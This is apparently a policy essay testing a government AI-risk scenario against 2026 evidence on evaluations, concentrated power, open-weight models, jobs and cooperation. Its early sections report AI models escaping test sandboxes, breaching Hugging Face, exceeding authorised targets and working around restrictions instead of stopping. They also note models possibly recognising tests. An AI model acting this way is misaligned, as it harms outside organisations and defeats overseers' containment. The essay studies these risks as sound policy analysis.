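If evaluators can test only a sample of uses, and the system may recognise the tests, a pass can be useful evidence but cannot prove that the system will be safe in use. OpenAI built a new test after its models escaped a test environment in July and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

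That is a large improvement on a problem OpenAI already knew about. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, particularly if a model can recognise the set-up.

The best outside assessment of how much such evidence can prove comes from METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

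The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their finding suggests that the world had not yet reached the knife edge in July, because outside reviewers could still reasonably judge the risk to be low. But it also supports GO-Science's central concern, because confidence that rests mainly on a model being unable to do enough damage weakens as models become more capable. The system in the Knife Edge scenario can do almost anything, so its evaluators would have to rely on the safeguards and tests that METR found least convincing.

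Several incidents in 2026 also show that a model can behave well in many tests and still act outside its instructions. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

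In October 2026 Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

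These cases are good evidence that models sometimes exceed their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they have hidden goals. Kagi News reported that experts cited by Reuters said the incidents they had seen by early September did not show machines developing a will of their own. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, was more concerned that autonomous systems could find unexpected ways to pursue the goals people had given them. The scenario's system would be harder to deal with because it passes its checks, so evaluators would have no visible failure to investigate.

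### Could a failure become a catastrophe?

So far the argument shows only that evaluators might not know whether a system is safe. The argument for catastrophe also depends on self-improvement. A system that improves itself might quickly become more capable than the version people tested, and a failure might then be impossible to reverse.

This is the most disputed part of the argument. In 2023 many experts considered existential risk from AI very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. To pose such a risk, GO-Science wrote, a system would need some control over things with very large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and would then have to manipulate them while defeating people's attempts to stop it. Some experts also worried that debate about hypothetical disasters would draw attention away from harms already happening.

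GO-Science nevertheless concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out the risk. It listed several abilities that would increase it, including autonomy, self-improvement, situational awareness and the ability to avoid oversight or shutdown. The Knife Edge system is highly autonomous and might have the others. But GO-Science did not give it control of critical systems in the scenario, and said only that an uncontrolled superintelligence could be catastrophic if it had such access.

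Rapid self-improvement may also face a practical limit. If a better model needs a training run on the scale of Astra's, a system could not easily start one without people noticing the enormous use of chips and electricity. They might then be able to intervene, if they could still halt the system. This limit would matter less if AI could greatly reduce the computing power that training needs, and the people in METR's pilot were using AI to speed up a training script.

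Some evidence suggests that this part of the scenario deserves attention well before 2030. METR's evaluators had access to extensive non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

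Crossing a warning threshold means that outside evaluators with unusually good access could not rule out that an important warning point had passed. The model may still be unable to improve itself without people. GO-Science took a slightly stronger position in 2026 than in 2023, warning that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. It still gave no estimate of how likely that was.

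## Concentrated power, dependence on AI and weak cooperation

In the Knife Edge scenario, a private company owns the system, which would be a problem for governments even if the system were safe. Only a few labs are close behind and open-source developers are "nowhere near", so businesses and households come to depend on the system. This gives its owner, and to a lesser extent the other labs, power that governments struggle to check.

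### How this differs from ordinary market dominance

A company that dominates an ordinary market can overcharge customers or shut out competitors. Governments can respond in familiar ways, such as fining the company, breaking it up or making it share what it owns.

The owner of a nearly general AI system would have wider power, because hospitals, banks and government departments would all use the same system. One decision about its price, availability or safeguards would affect all of them. The owner would also know much more about the system than any regulator. GO-Science warned in 2023 that people without access to models in development would find it hard to monitor them, and that the companies behind a few closed models might have too much influence over regulation.

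The usual remedies could also backfire. If a government made the company share its model with competitors, the company would lose market power, but more people would have a system that might be dangerous.

"Technocratic societies", one of GO-Science's wildcards, goes further than the Knife Edge scenario. In it, states fear they are becoming beholden to technology companies, which can influence world events at least as effectively as states can.

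Evidence from late 2026 supports some of the scenario's economic and political assumptions much better than others.

| Assumption | Evidence by late 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One company leads, with a few others close behind | Two US companies are roughly level | Partial |
| Open-weight developers are nowhere near | They are about four months behind overall and six to seven in cybersecurity | Poor |
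| A widely used system is hard to pause | Labs have paused training, but not a product that the public depends on | Untested |
| Businesses adopt AI widely | About a quarter of UK firms use it | Not yet |
| Net job losses are limited | US white-collar jobs have fallen while other jobs have grown, and AI's role is unclear | Fair so far |
| Some employers shorten the working week | AI saves time on some tasks, but there is no clear sign of shorter weeks | Unsupported |
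| AI drives a major medical breakthrough in 2025 | A drug found with AI began its final stage of trials in 2026 | Late |
| The public favours more advanced AI | UK opinion is mixed, and most US adults think AI is developing too fast | Poor |
| Cooperation is slow and a race follows | Agreements are voluntary, and the US and China are competing | Good |

### Who leads the frontier

No company has the lead that GO-Science imagined. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, and Google also makes some of the strongest models. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can usually switch to another, which limits what any of them can demand.

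This is less reassuring for a government outside the United States, because all three companies are American. GO-Science wrote in 2026 that only US or Chinese labs had the resources to achieve AGI within five years. Chip supply is even more concentrated, with Nvidia holding 92% of the market for the graphics processors AI companies use.

The labs also keep some of their best systems to themselves. OpenAI used an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In November Anthropic published cryptography results that an internal Claude model had found, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Comparisons of public models may therefore miss a large private lead. A lab could also use such a model to speed up its own research, and competition between public products would not remove that advantage.

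Governments have some influence over the labs, partly as customers. In the United States, for example, AI companies have signed large military contracts. But a government that relies on a supplier for defence may be reluctant to confront it. Formal checks are still limited. The White House has a framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it is voluntary and did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

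### How far behind open-weight models are

Most of the experts GO-Science consulted in 2023 expected open-source models would not catch up, because academics and volunteers could not afford enough computing power. They were probably right about the cost, but well-funded companies, many of them Chinese, now publish the weights of very capable models. GO-Science had noticed that Meta could afford to do this, but it did not include that possibility in the scenario.

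Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap on its index was 8 points. In April, for example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was three months and about 7 points, so open-weight developers have stayed close but have not caught up.

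The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in earlier tests. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2, the open-weight model AISI ranked highest, to be significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

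A gap of months weakens the argument about concentrated power for most everyday uses. A retailer can run a customer service assistant on the best technology from six months ago, and nobody can cut it off from a model it has already downloaded. GO-Science wrote in 2026 that a three-month gap was "almost nothing" for adoption across society, although it still mattered in the race between developers.

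The argument is stronger where a small lead can be decisive, as in cyber-attacks or AI research. If a system could improve itself, its owner might turn a four-month lead into a much longer one. A lead of the same length also matters more when progress is fast. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 15 points higher in November than GPT-5.5 Pro did in April. A developer half a year behind could therefore trail by almost twice the average points gap that Epoch AI measured in May.

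### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which led the investigation, found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier.

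The companies it examined included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Other evidence suggests wide use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. That figure counts models rather than users, so it is weak evidence of how many businesses rely on them.

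The chairmen want the United States to build its own alternatives, and they are openly alarmed in their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even so, the three named companies are good evidence that open-weight models now compete for ordinary business, which they could hardly do if they were far behind the frontier.

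This competition may not last. The committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese developers had begun trying to make money from their position. If US labs could prevent the extraction, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the market might look more like the scenario's.

Dependence can also build up around a cheap supplier. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small US telephone companies kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. Replacing a model is often easier than replacing a telephone network, but a company that has built many products around one model would still have to test and adapt all of them.

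### Why a widely used system is hard to withdraw

Dependence on AI makes the safety problem worse. Suspending a system that hospitals and banks use every day would certainly cause disruption, even if the suspected danger turned out not to exist. The more businesses have reorganised their work around the system, the stronger the evidence of danger a government is likely to demand before suspending it.

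This is why GO-Science wanted developers to design rapid recall and containment mechanisms before anyone needed them. As well as an off switch, a good mechanism would probably need to give users a fallback, such as an older model or trained staff, and make clear to everyone who had the authority to order a recall. Experts disagreed in 2023 about whether developers could build reliable shutdown systems, partly because they did not know whether future models would try to avoid being switched off.

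People are already giving AI systems more responsibility. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to other software and found that, from December 2024 to July 2025, a growing number of new finance tools gave AI more autonomy, including the ability to transfer assets and trade. The study counted the tools available, which is weaker evidence of dependence than measuring how much work banks could not do without them.

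A recall would be easier than in the scenario if there were several competing suppliers, because customers could switch to another company's model if that company had enough computing capacity. Switching would not help if all the leading models had the same fault.

Open-weight models are harder to recall because downloaded copies stay in circulation, and even a model some months behind the frontier can do damage. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to help protect itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems. But a government that encourages open models to limit the power of the big labs would give up some of its ability to withdraw a dangerous one.

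### What OpenAI's pauses show

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

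OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop model output from any task running on OpenAI's computers within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it.

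The pauses are encouraging because OpenAI stopped valuable work while competitors were close behind. The reviews also follow GO-Science's advice to prepare early, since they give OpenAI a chance to find problems before customers depend on a model.

But both pauses concerned models in development, not products in wide public use, and the delay mostly affected OpenAI itself. A halt within 35 seconds would solve only the technical part of pausing a system that society relies on. Someone would still have to decide that the danger justified the disruption, and businesses would have to keep operating afterwards. A developer could test this better by withdrawing a popular model for several days and seeing whether its customers could cope.

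### Adoption, jobs and medicine

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The share of UK firms using it has more than doubled since late 2023, but GO-Science put it at only about one in four in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used AI. If the share doubled again by 2030, about half of firms would use AI, which would be much closer to the scenario.

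AI adoption already fits the scenario fairly well. In 2026 large UK businesses were well ahead of smaller ones, and use was lower among older, poorer and less educated people.

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said the gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

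AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In early 2024, almost a year after the count begins, leading models could complete only software tasks that take a person a few minutes. GO-Science found in 2026 that hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and those more exposed to AI, but found little robust evidence that AI was responsible. The US figures are so far compatible with limited net job losses, because total employment has grown. But they suggest that young people looking for a first office job may suffer even when few existing workers are made redundant, a problem the scenario barely considers.

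The assumption about shorter working weeks has little support. Studies have found productivity gains of up to 56% on certain tasks, but GO-Science said it was uncertain whether these would lead to gains for whole firms or the economy. Even if they did, an employer could use the time saved to produce more or hire fewer people.

AI has not yet produced the medical breakthrough that the scenario places in 2025. The best candidate among new drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, in September 2026 (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so the drug could still arrive around 2030.

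### Public opinion

Actual public opinion of AI is much less favourable than in the scenario. UK surveys from 2024 and 2025 found that people hoped AI would improve healthcare and crime prevention but worried about jobs and misinformation, and most thought regulation was falling behind. In the United States, most adults think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

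GO-Science expected people to use AI more as they came to like it, but use has grown even though many people remain uneasy about it. That unease could make a pause politically easier than in the scenario, at least until people had to give up a service they used every day.

### Cooperation and the race

The scenario's account of slow cooperation has held up well, and the United States and China are already in something like the "dash for AI" that its short version describes.

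At the 2023 summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the United States and the UK were the only participants that refused to sign the joint statement. By then, US policy had moved away from safety and towards growth and global leadership.

In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). These commitments are more practical than those of the Bletchley Declaration. However, the two leading AI powers, the United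 States and China, did not sign, and neither did Meta or Google, one of the strongest labs.

The UK wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is still only a proposal, and its prospects depend heavily on the US government.

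President Donald Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These remarks leave some room for a modest agreement on incidents or testing, but little for binding limits on the most capable systems.

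### Comparing events with a policy-off scenario

The UK government has acted since 2023, contrary to the policy-off assumption. It set up the institute now called AISI, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The assumption is closer to the truth on legislation. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

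Other countries' policies cause less difficulty in judging the scenario, because the policy-off rule covers only the UK. But UK policy can change the outcomes people would judge the scenario by. If AISI found a dangerous fault and a developer fixed it before release, events would look safer than the scenario because policy had worked, and that would be no reason to think GO-Science had exaggerated the danger.
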